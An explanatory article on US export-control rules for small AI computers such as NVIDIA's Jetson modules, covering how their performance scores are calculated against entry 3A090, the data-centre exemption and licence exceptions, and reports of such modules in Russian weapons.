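# Export controls on small AI computers for robots, cars and drones, and their use in weapons

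## Small AI computers and the ways a state can control their export

Small AI computers are circuit boards, some smaller than a credit card, that let a robot, car, camera or drone run artificial-intelligence software without a link to a data centre. The United States restricts exports of the fastest AI chips, which are used in data centres, mainly by setting performance limits. Most small AI computers fall below those limits, but Ukrainian military intelligence has reported finding them in Russian drones and in a cruise missile. Judging whether the performance limits or the enforcement of other rules is at fault requires a rough understanding of what this hardware can do and how export law classifies it.

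### The module and its carrier board

An embedded AI module is a small board with a processor, an AI accelerator and memory, which a manufacturer builds into a larger machine. A typical one is the Jetson Orin NX, made by NVIDIA, the American company that also sells the best-known data-centre AI chips. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the 16-gigabyte version measures 69.6 by 45 millimetres and draws between 10 and 40 watts. It has an eight-core Arm processor for general computing and a 1,024-core graphics processor (GPU) for the large amount of simple arithmetic that neural networks require. Two smaller engines only run certain kinds of trained neural network. All of these share the same 16 gigabytes of memory, so they can all use a camera image without copying it.

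The module cannot work on its own because it has no power socket, camera socket or built-in storage, only a 260-pin edge connector like the one on a stick of laptop RAM. It plugs into a carrier board, which supplies power and connects the module to cameras, motors and radios. NVIDIA sells developer kits that include both boards, but many other companies make carrier boards, often for one particular machine. The finished computer inside a drone may therefore come from a firm that never bought anything directly from NVIDIA.

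The module's price is modest. A German shop was offering it for €685, including tax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*.

### What a TOPS figure means

Sellers rate these boards in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. The rating depends heavily on how the seller counts operations.

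One choice is the number format, which sets how many bits are used for each of the many numbers, called parameters, that make up a neural network. INT8 uses 8-bit whole numbers, while FP16 uses 16 bits and allows fractions. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less memory, and on most AI chips halving the length roughly doubles the speed. A trained network usually works well with shorter numbers, but training needs longer ones for at least part of the work.

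The other choice is whether the speed figure assumes sparsity. According to NVIDIA's preliminary data sheet for the Orin NX, engineers can set some of a network's parameters to zero without spoiling its answers, and the chip can then skip them and run up to twice as fast. A dense figure is the speed when the chip does every multiplication, while a sparse figure assumes this skipping and is out of reach for a network that hasn't been thinned out. The data sheet rates the 16-gigabyte module at 100 TOPS sparse and 50 dense, both in INT8.

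In January 2025 a software release added a faster "Super Mode", and NVIDIA now rates the same module at 157 TOPS sparse and 78 dense. The published clock speeds explain the increase. In the original rating of 100 sparse TOPS, the two small engines supplied 20 each and the GPU supplied the other 60. The new mode raises the GPU's top clock from 918 to 1,173 megahertz, which increases its share to about 77 TOPS. It also doubles the clock of the small engines, which increases their combined share from 40 to 80, for a total of 157. The sparse rating rose by more than half, and the top power setting rose from 25 to 40 watts, without any change to the silicon.

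Comparing different generations of computer is even harder. NVIDIA's *Back to School* page lists the newer Jetson Thor kit at 2,070 trillion operations per second and the older AGX Orin kit at 275, which makes Thor look about 7.5 times as fast. But the Thor figure is for 4-bit numbers and the Orin figure is for 8-bit numbers. If halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, Thor is a little under four times as fast as Orin at the same length. A law that limits speed therefore has to define how speed is measured. The American law does this by counting dense operations and multiplying by the length of the numbers in bits.

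### Running a model and training one

Training produces a model by repeatedly showing a network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting every parameter slightly. Inference means running the finished model on new input, such as a camera frame. Training and inference place very different demands on a computer, and this difference explains most of what a Jetson can and cannot do.

A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs 4 gigabytes to store its parameters when they are compressed to 4 bits each. That fits on the Orin Nano, which is cheaper than the Orin NX. The Nano's $249 kit has 8 gigabytes of memory, and NVIDIA advertises the Nano for models of up to this size. Training the same model by the usual method takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, because the computer also has to store corrections to the parameters and running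 averages of those corrections. This is eight times the memory of the Orin NX.

Training a large language model on one of these computers would also take too long. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. An Orin NX running nonstop at its full dense rating of 78 TOPS would need nearly 300 years. The actual time would be longer, because part of the 78 TOPS comes from the small engines, which cannot train models.

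Data-centre accelerators are designed to shorten that time. NVIDIA's H100, which is often used for comparison, is about 25 times as fast as the Orin NX in dense INT8 and draws up to 700 watts. It has 80 gigabytes of its own memory, which it can read more than 30 times as quickly as the Orin NX reads its memory. It costs tens of thousands of dollars. The widest gap is in networking. Training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. An H100 has dedicated links to its neighbours with a capacity of 900 gigabytes per second, while the Orin NX has a one-gigabit Ethernet port, which is several thousand times slower. Some engineers retrain small networks on a Jetson, but the normal practice is to train on bigger machines and copy the finished file across.

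Recognising objects in a picture needs far less computing than holding a conversation. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) includes a test of an Orin NX held to 10 watts, its lowest setting. Running YOLO11n, a free detection network with only a few million parameters, the module processed 43.7 drone images per second. Raising the limit to 15 watts did not increase the speed, so power was evidently not the limiting factor. YOLO11n scored 37.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well a network finds and labels objects. Slower networks in the same test processed 24.5 and 11.5 images per second at 10 watts.

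A second test, in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), used the weaker Orin Nano. A detector designed for small objects seen from the air processed 24.3 images per second on 11.4 watts. The paper cites 20 per second as the usual minimum for a drone flying below 30 kilometres an hour. A missile flies much faster and would need a much higher rate. Still, both tests ran civilian research software on unmodified boards, and neither came close to the limit of the power supply.

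### Four questions about a shipment

Export control laws let a government forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it. A licence covers specific goods going to a specific recipient for a specific purpose. Goods with both civilian and military uses are called dual-use goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls them under the Export Administration Regulations. Separate State Department rules cover most weapons.

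The regulations cover a great deal more than they restrict. They apply to purely civilian products too, but only a relatively small share of exports needs a licence application, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730* notes. Whether a given shipment does depends on the answers to four questions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* sets out for exporters: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (There is a fifth, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project.)

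The answer to the first question is an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives to each entry in its catalogue, the Commerce Control List. The BIS page *Classify your item* explains that each code has a digit for the broad category, a letter for the type of product, and three digits for the specific entry. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical goods, and computers containing such chips have 4A090. Exporters normally classify their own goods, often by asking the manufacturer, and are responsible for any mistakes.

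Many entries depend on technical measurements. BIS prefers these because precise figures let a company work out for itself whether an entry covers its product, while looser criteria would leave it dependent on officials' interpretations. The drawback is that an entry does not cover a product just under its figure, however the product is later used.

Anything that falls under the regulations but matches no entry on the list is EAR99, a residual class. The eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* assigns air rifles and rifle-scope mounts to it, for example. EAR99 goods can go to most places without a licence, and people in the trade often describe them as uncontrolled, which is misleading because the classification settles only the first of the four questions.

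If goods have an ECCN, the exporter next checks the destination. The ECCN entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security, and the exporter looks these up in a table of countries. A mark in the cell for that reason and country means the sale needs a licence, unless an exception applies. A few embargoed countries have their own, stricter rules, and Russia has extra rules in addition to those in the table.

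For every product they cover, including those classified as EAR99, the regulations restrict who may receive it and how it may be used. The government publishes lists of companies and people who may not receive American goods, or may receive them only under licence. It also restricts certain uses, including some military ones. These restrictions apply regardless of a chip's speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) warns senders that even gifts and low-technology consumer goods may need a licence, depending on their destination or recipient. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA regards the Jetson Orin as not export-controlled, but that claim can only be about the product itself, since an export can still be restricted because of its recipient or use.

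These controls rely on the exporter knowing the real buyer and use. Diversion is the movement of a product from its declared buyer or use to a forbidden one. For example, a distributor could sell two hundred modules to a firm that says it makes warehouse robots, and the firm could pass them on to a drone factory, even if the distributor's paperwork was in order. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its modules are not available in Russia, that many resellers offer used ones, and that it cannot track products after sale.

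### Goods made outside the United States

The warehouse firm in that example may have broken American law even if it has no presence in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* keeps US-origin goods subject to US export regulations wherever they are, so sending them from one foreign country to another can need a licence, just as the first export can.

Goods made abroad are harder to classify, and they matter here because NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States but has them made by contract factories in Asia. Two main tests can bring a foreign-made product under American rules. Under the first, the whole product is subject to the regulations if American parts that are controlled for the destination make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The threshold is 10 per cent for the most heavily embargoed countries, and for some sensitive parts any amount is enough.

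The other test, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how the product was made. It applies to a foreign product if it was made directly with specified American technology or software, or if it came from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. The product does not need to contain any American parts. Chip factories nearly everywhere use some American tools or design software, so the test can cover an enormous range of semiconductor goods.

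A second condition, about the destination or the buyer, limits the rule. The rule has several versions, each pairing a kind of product with a place or a list of companies. The version for Russia covers foreign goods made with American technology or software from any entry on the control list, provided the goods themselves appear on that list or on certain supplementary lists of industrial and consumer items. It applies when the seller has "knowledge" that the goods are bound for Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea. A product that meets both conditions is subject to the regulations. The same four questions as before then determine whether the sale needs a licence.

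The performance limits on AI chips belong to the first of those questions, and the US government designed them chiefly with the training of large models in mind. Speed is a sensible measure for that purpose, since developers want as many operations per second as they can afford. It is a poor guide to what a chip can do in a weapon. A drone that has to pick out a vehicle in a camera image needs to do so a few dozen times a second on a small battery, and computing power beyond that is useful but not essential. Somebody else can have trained the model long before, on hardware in a data centre.

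## How the US performance thresholds are calculated, and where small modules fall

The American limits on AI chips are based on a score called total processing performance (TPP), which exporters calculate from speed figures that chip makers publish. The Jetson Orin modules score far below every limit. The newest module, Jetson Thor, comes within 14 per cent of the only limit that matters for hardware of its kind.

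### From TOPS to total processing performance

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic as one small calculation, repeated an enormous number of times: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate and write it as D = A × B + C. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole of entry 3A090, MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula is:

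TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The 2 is there because data sheets customarily count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. So 2 × MacTOPS is usually the TOPS figure on the data sheet, or the TFLOPS figure, which is the same count for numbers with fractions. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, so the GPU and the two small engines in an Orin NX all count.

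In the entry's worked example, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 600 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second also scores 4,800. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed a chip gains from shorter numbers, so a maker can advertise a high 4-bit speed without raising the chip's legal score.

Exporters must use the dense figure, even for a chip that can skip zeros. If different number formats give different scores, the highest one counts. The speed used is the theoretical peak, which BIS takes to be the highest value the maker claims in its own literature, so nobody has to test the chip. The customer's settings don't affect the score, so an Orin NX that a drone builder limits to 10 watts has the same score as one running at full power.

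### The four thresholds

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes every logic die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that all advanced chips now use. BIS added this measure to stop buyers getting round a limit on speed by combining many smaller chips.

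The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, listed four combinations in August 2026 that put a chip into 3A090:

| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

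(A further paragraph, 3A090.c, covers stacks of very fast memory and has no bearing on Jetson modules, which use the ordinary low-power kind.)

A data-centre chip that scores 2,000 and has a die of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls under a.2. With a die of 500 square millimetres, the density is 4 and the chip falls under b.2. At 700, the density is 2.9 and the chip is outside the entry. A larger, more expensive chip can therefore be easier to export than a smaller one with the same speed.

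NVIDIA has designed chips to fall just below these thresholds before. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) name the H20, which NVIDIA made mainly for export, as one of the fastest data-centre chips that the thresholds did not cover in early 2025. It performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2.

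Only one threshold in the table matters for a robot or car computer, a score of 4,800. A note to the entry excludes any chip that scores below this if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. A non-data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more is on the list, though licence exceptions may still allow its export.

### What the 2022 rule measured

BIS created entry 3A090 on 7 October 2022. The entry applied only to China and a few other highly controlled destinations, and it followed notices that the government had sent to NVIDIA and AMD in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

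In that first version, as Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise it, a chip was controlled only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. The link condition makes sense if the concern is training large models, which depends on fast connections between chips. NVIDIA's A100, then its most widely used data-centre chip, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

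The controls were easy to avoid because they applied only to chips that met both conditions. NVIDIA released the A800, essentially an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a similar variant of the much faster H100. Both kept their full speed in the arithmetic that AI uses, and NVIDIA could sell both to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and made up for the slower links with better software, so the missing bandwidth was only a minor obstacle for a skilled team.

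In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition and introduced the present thresholds, which took effect that November. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) says BIS described the new rules as closing loopholes. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 text. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed, but said it had also rewritten 3A090 to make the calculations easier. The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement well beyond China, to dozens of countries that the government regards as risks for proliferation or diversion.

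Under the 2022 test, a chip with slow links was not controlled, however fast the chip itself was, and robot and car chips have slow links. Jetson Thor's main connections to other machines are four 25-gigabit Ethernet ports and an eight-lane PCI Express port, which together carry about 90 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Since November 2023, slow links have no longer kept a chip off the control list, and a score of 4,800 is enough to list a chip made for a car.

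### Scores for real hardware

The table below applies the formula to published speeds. It includes the Jetson TX2 of 2017 as an older module and the H100 for comparison. The last column gives the largest die area at which the density would still reach 5.92, the 3A090.a.2 threshold for data-centre chips.

| Hardware | Headline figure | Dense figure | Bit length | TPP | Area for a density of 5.92 |
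|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 | 1.33 TFLOPS, 16-bit | 1.33 | 16 | 21 | none: score under 1,600 |
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 GB | 157 TOPS, sparse 8-bit | 78.5 | 8 | 628 | none: score under 1,600 |
| Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 275 TOPS, sparse 8-bit | 137.5 | 8 | 1,100 | none: score under 1,600 |
| Jetson Thor T4000 | 1,200 TFLOPS, sparse 4-bit | 600 | 4 | 2,400 | 405 mm² |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2,070 TFLOPS, sparse 4-bit | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 | 699 mm² |
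| Drive Thor (car computer) | 2,000 TFLOPS, 4-bit | 1,000, if the headline is sparse | 4 | 4,000 | 676 mm² |
| Horizon Journey 6P (Chinese car chip) | 560 TOPS | 560, if the headline is dense 8-bit | 8 | 4,480 | 757 mm² |
| H100 | 1,979 TFLOPS, sparse 16-bit | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | actual area 814 mm², density 19.4 |

The Orin modules in the table are clearly below the thresholds. The AGX Orin, the fastest of its generation, would need to be more than four times as fast to reach 4,800. Even if NVIDIA sold it for data centres, its score would be below 1,600, so the size of its die would not matter.

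The Thor figures come from the data sheet by NVIDIA (2026), which lists dense speeds for the T5000 of 1,035 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 517 trillion at 8 bits. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives 517 trillion at 16 bits with sparsity, or about 259 trillion without. All three formats give a score of about 4,140, as expected if speed doubles each time the numbers halve in length.

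The scores of the two car chips are less certain because their makers don't say whether the performance figures assume sparsity. NVIDIA rates Drive Thor at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits. If those figures were dense, the score would be 8,000 and the chip would be on the list. They almost certainly assume sparsity, which halves the score, because Drive Thor has the same type and number of processor cores and the same memory bandwidth as the Jetson T5000, whose 8-bit figure with sparsity is 1,035 trillion. Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that designs chips for driver assistance, rates its Journey 6P at 560 TOPS. That gives a score of 4,480 if the figure is dense and 8-bit, but 2,240 if it assumes sparsity.

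Policy researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one example. On that scale, a T5000 is about 0.26 and an Orin NX about 0.04.

### How close Thor comes

The T5000 is 660 points short of the 4,800 threshold, but it would score 8,280 if the law counted sparse speeds.

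Exporters are supposed to add up all of a chip's processing units, so the result also depends on which parts count. The T5000's score of 4,140 covers only its tensor cores, the part of the GPU that does matrix arithmetic. The usual H100 figure of 15,824 is calculated the same way. The T5000's separate vision accelerator adds about 40 points. Its general-purpose GPU cores, which perform 8 trillion 32-bit operations per second, would add another 258 if they counted separately. The total would then be about 4,440, still under the threshold.

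The T5000 would reach the 4,800 threshold if its GPU's top speed, now 1.575 gigahertz, were 16 per cent higher. The Super Mode release raised the Orin NX's GPU clock by 28 per cent, which shows that a module can gain that much speed after its design is finished. The same increase would bring the T5000's score to about 5,300, because the legal score is based on the performance the maker claims, though Thor's silicon and cooling may not be able to handle it. NVIDIA's next generation of robot computers will exceed 4,800 unless the company limits their performance or BIS raises the threshold.

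Thor falls outside 3A090 for now because NVIDIA does not market it for data centres. Its performance would otherwise put it within the thresholds at any normal die size, so the result does not depend on the die area, which NVIDIA's specification tables for the module omit. Chip factories cannot normally print a single die larger than about 858 square millimetres. At that size, a T5000 would have a performance density of 4.8, which is within 3A090.b, and at 699 square millimetres or less it would be within 3A090.a. The T4000 has a score of exactly 2,400, the bottom of the range in b.1, and any single die would give it a density well above 1.6. If NVIDIA marketed either chip for data centres, it would need a licence to send it to China.

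Chips that 3A090 doesn't cover may still fall under 3A991.p in the eCFR, which has a much lower threshold and covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second (TOPS), regardless of bit length. Every chip in the table except the TX2 easily passes 8 TOPS, though another entry may take precedence for a particular product, for instance because it contains encryption. Chips in 3A991 are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which alone require a licence for very few countries. However, these chips are on the control list and are not EAR99, which matters for sales to Russia because the rule on foreign-made goods covers products on the list.

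### Several chips in one computer

Drones and robots usually carry a single AI chip, but car makers often put several in one computer. Entry 4A090 covers a computer, or a part of one, if at least one chip inside it reaches a 3A090 threshold. An exporter therefore checks each chip separately instead of adding up their performance, though the processing units within a single chip do count together. If the note on data centres excludes a chip from 3A090, then 4A090 doesn't cover the computer containing it either.

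NVIDIA's Drive AGX Pegasus, a car computer from 2018, shows the effect. An NVIDIA slide lists it at 320 TOPS, with a combined 60 from two Xavier processors and 260 from two separate GPUs. If those are 8-bit figures, the whole computer scores 2,560, but each GPU scores 1,040 and each Xavier 240, so no chip reaches even 1,600.

The industrial computer IGX Thor, which pairs the Thor chip with an optional graphics card, can have a total score well above 4,800 without containing a single chip over that line. With the smaller card, NVIDIA gives a combined speed of 4,293 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second. Thor supplies 2,070 of that, which leaves 2,223 for the card. Halving these figures to get dense speeds, then multiplying by the bit length of four, gives scores of 4,140 for Thor and about 4,450 for the card, or nearly 8,600 together. The larger card scores about 7,000 on its own, and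 one such chip is enough for 4A090 to cover the whole computer.

US law also has a limit for whole computers. Entry 4A003, which long predates the AI controls, covers computers whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops, and exporters calculate this by adding up the performance of the processors. But the measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but neural networks do not. Makers of robot and car chips leave out nearly all the circuitry for it, so a box full of Jetson modules would fall far below the limit.

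### The 2026 rule for China

Officials used to review licence applications for 3A090 chips bound for China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

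Two products that the rule names fall below those figures. NVIDIA's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, but a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, against about 3,350 for the H100. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. TPP doesn't measure how quickly a chip can fetch the numbers it multiplies, so the bandwidth limit covers that.

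The applicant must meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country. BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China from third countries and to chips shipped to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

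The shift was large for data centres. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the fastest NVIDIA chip available in the United States with the fastest NVIDIA could export. They put the gap at 23.6 times under the 2025 thresholds, falling to 3.54 times once the H200 became available to approved customers.

The Orin NX scores 628, which is also below 21,000, but the new policy does not affect it. The policy governs how officials review applications under 3A090 and the related entries, and sellers of Orin modules do not need to apply under those entries.

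### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the most ambitious of the American AI chip rules, did not change the thresholds. Issued in the Biden administration's last days, it extended licensing for the chips in 3A090.a to the whole world, including allies, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It also added a control on the parameters of certain advanced AI models. Most companies had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

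That month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, but it left the text in place. In mid-August 2026 the eCFR still showed a licence requirement for 3A090.a to "any destination worldwide", so a reader who consults only the code will be misled about current practice.

The announcement also created doubt about an older requirement. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, had needed a licence for listed chips even at their sites abroad. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), and exporters asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS answered in June 2026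 that the requirement still applied.

The diffusion rule changed where listed chips could be sent without a licence, and the June guidance concerns who may receive them. Both apply to items in 3A090.a, 4A090.a and their companion entries, and the guidance also covers 3A090.b and 4A090.b. Jetson modules are in none of these entries, so full enforcement of the diffusion rule would not have changed their export status.

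## Why chips for cars and robots are treated differently from data-centre chips

Jetson Thor stays off the American control list because a note to entry 3A090 in the eCFR exempts chips with a total processing performance under 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip loses the exemption if it is either designed or marketed for data centres, so one that a company designed for robots but also advertises for server racks counts as a data-centre chip.

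The exemption dates from October 2023, when BIS also introduced the density thresholds. The link condition in the 2022 rule had kept gaming cards off the list. The new thresholds were low enough to catch even a mid-range gaming card, and BIS evidently did not want to require licences for those cards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the change at the time as an exemption for consumer chips. Chips for cars and robots benefit from the same wording.

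### The four possible outcomes

An exporter has to establish what the chip is for and then look up its score. Exporters can still ship some listed chips under a licence exception, a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. The two relevant exceptions are Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

| Designed or marketed for data centres? | Score | In 3A090? | NAC or ACA available? |
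|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 (3A090.a) | Yes | No |
| Yes | Within the lower bands of 3A090.b | Yes | Yes |
| No | Under 4,800, at any density | No | Not needed |
| No | 4,800 or more | Yes | Yes |

Density does not affect whether the controls apply to a chip that is not for data centres. A robot chip with a score of 4,700, for example, is exempt however small its die is.

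### What NAC and ACA require

NAC covers exports to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also covers exports to companies with a headquarters or parent company in those places, wherever the companies themselves are located. ACA covers the rest of the world. According to BIS's published text, both require a written purchase order, except for commercial samples, and only NAC requires advance notice.

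The exporter must send that notice at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The notice must give the chip's score, density and memory bandwidth, and list the approvals the customer has received in the past 12 months. If the chips are going into a computing cluster, the exporter must also state the cluster's total score and who will use it. One notice can cover repeated shipments to the same customer, up to the quantity and value it states.

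BIS then either confirms that the exporter can use NAC or tells them to apply for a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Clarifies Notification And Licensing Requirements*, which summarises answers that BIS published in December 2023, says the agency reviews each notice for national security concerns and can require a licence even for an eligible chip, for example because of the quantity or the buyer. At the time, BIS had no plans to publish a list of eligible chips.

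According to BIS's *License exceptions*, an NAC notice may name only one end user and no more than six items, and a distributor may not be a party to it. A company that sells one computer to a few Chinese carmakers could work within these limits. But gaming cards and robot modules mostly reach buyers through distributors and shops, so NAC is of little use for selling them in China.

ACA also covers transfers inside China. A Chinese company that received a chip under NAC can apparently sell it to another company in China without a new notice to BIS, provided it has a purchase order and no other restriction applies.

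Licence exceptions NAC and ACA don't help a seller who wants to supply Russia. Apart from one narrow case, they are unavailable where parts 744 or 746 of the regulations require a licence. Those parts contain the rules on forbidden users and uses and on embargoed countries.

BIS changed the wider rules again on 19 November 2026. The new rule formally rescinded the diffusion rule and removed two other licence exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The firm's list of significant changes does not include NAC, ACA or the data-centre note.

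### Who decides what a chip is for

As with any other item, the exporter classifies the chip first, usually relying on the chip's maker. Nobody has to send BIS evidence in advance for an exempt chip. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS for a formal classification, and BIS can challenge a wrong classification after the sale.

The evidence of how a maker designed and marketed a chip is mostly documentary, and a NAC notice must include a data sheet or similar document showing this. Physical features presumably matter too, since a card that has no fan and depends on a server rack's airflow is hard to present as a gaming product. Contract terms may also help a maker's case. In late 2017 NVIDIA added a clause to the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards that forbids their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Its motive was presumably commercial, since its data-centre cards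 cost far more, but the clause is now useful evidence for export purposes.

The entry does not define "data centre" or specify whose marketing counts. Connect Tech, a Canadian company, has sold a rack server holding 24 Jetson TX2 modules. If another firm advertised a similar server with Thor modules to cloud providers, it would be marketing a Thor product for data centres even if NVIDIA never did. Because the entry covers chips, the more natural reading is that only the chip maker's marketing counts, but a cautious exporter would ask BIS first.

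(Contract chip factories start from the opposite assumption: a separate note makes them presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres unless they can show otherwise in one of a few prescribed ways.)

### Products that contain a listed chip

Products with a listed chip inside can also fall under entries other than 4A090. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries to cover such products that already had a different code. For instance, an appliance that encrypts network traffic can move into 5A002.z because of the chip inside it. As with 4A090, a chip that the data-centre note exempts does not bring a product under these paragraphs.

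BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that its guidance on companies headquartered in China covers 3A090.a chips and all listed products containing them. In 2023 answers summarised by Mondaq, BIS extended NAC to 4A090 computers outside 4A090.a, the paragraph for the fastest chips, and warned that an encrypting appliance may have to meet the conditions of a separate encryption exception as well as those of NAC. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for .z products even for shipments worth less than $2,500.

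Whether 4A090 covers a general-purpose computer therefore depends on the chips inside it. An ordinary PC is not covered if its graphics chip is exempt, but the same PC is covered if it has an RTX 5090, a gaming card with a total processing performance of about 6,700. Licence exception NAC or ACA may still allow its export.

### Thor in a robot and in a car

Jetson Thor is exempt as long as NVIDIA sells it only for uses such as robots. If NVIDIA began marketing the T5000 for data centres, the availability of a licence exception would depend on the chip's die area. A die small enough to put the chip in 3A090.a would rule out both exceptions. With a larger die, the chip would fall in 3A090.b, and NVIDIA could use the NAC exception for exports to China.

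The same conclusion applies to Drive Thor, the car computer from the same chip family. The argument is, if anything, stronger for Drive Thor, because NVIDIA designs it to automotive safety standards and sells it to carmakers.

### DGX Spark

DGX Spark, which NVIDIA calls a personal AI supercomputer, is a desktop computer for AI software developers. NVIDIA rates it at 1,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations per second. The dense figure is half that, 500 trillion, which gives a score of 2,000, well under 4,800.

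With that score, it would need the exemption unless its die area were large. Its processor has two dies in one package, and both areas count under the guidance from BIS (2023). A data-centre version would fall under 3A090.a if the total area were 338 square millimetres or less, and under 3A090.b if it were above 338 but no more than 625 square millimetres.

The exemption for NVIDIA's DGX Spark looks sound unless the company starts selling racks of them. The Spark is a small desktop computer that runs from a wall socket, not a data-centre product. NVIDIA's marketing is a little awkward here, because the company also uses the DGX name for its data-centre servers and advertises how easily developers can move work from a Spark to a data centre. But moving work this way doesn't mean the Spark itself is used in a data centre.

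That argument does not extend to the larger DGX Station. It also stands beside a desk, but it contains a GB300, which is from the same processor family that NVIDIA sells for data-centre racks and has a score many times 4,800. The chip falls under 3A090.a whatever case it is in, and because NVIDIA markets it for data centres, it does not qualify for NAC or ACA.

### Gaming cards in a server

The test gives its strangest results for gaming cards. The table compares three of them with the L4, a data-centre card, using NVIDIA's published tensor-core speeds and die areas.

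| Card | Dense 8-bit TOPS | TPP | Die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 (data centre) | 242.5 | 1,940 | 294.5 mm² | 6.6 | 3A090.a, no NAC |
| RTX 4070 Ti (gaming) | 320.5 | 2,564 | 294.5 mm² | 8.7 | exempt |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 588.5 | 4,708 | 608.5 mm² | 7.7 | exempt |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 660.5 | 5,284 | 608.5 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a, NAC possible |

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti use the same die design. The gaming card is about a third faster, yet only the L4 needs a licence for China. The L4 has twice the memory and draws about a quarter of the power, which are advantages in a server, but the legal calculation includes neither.

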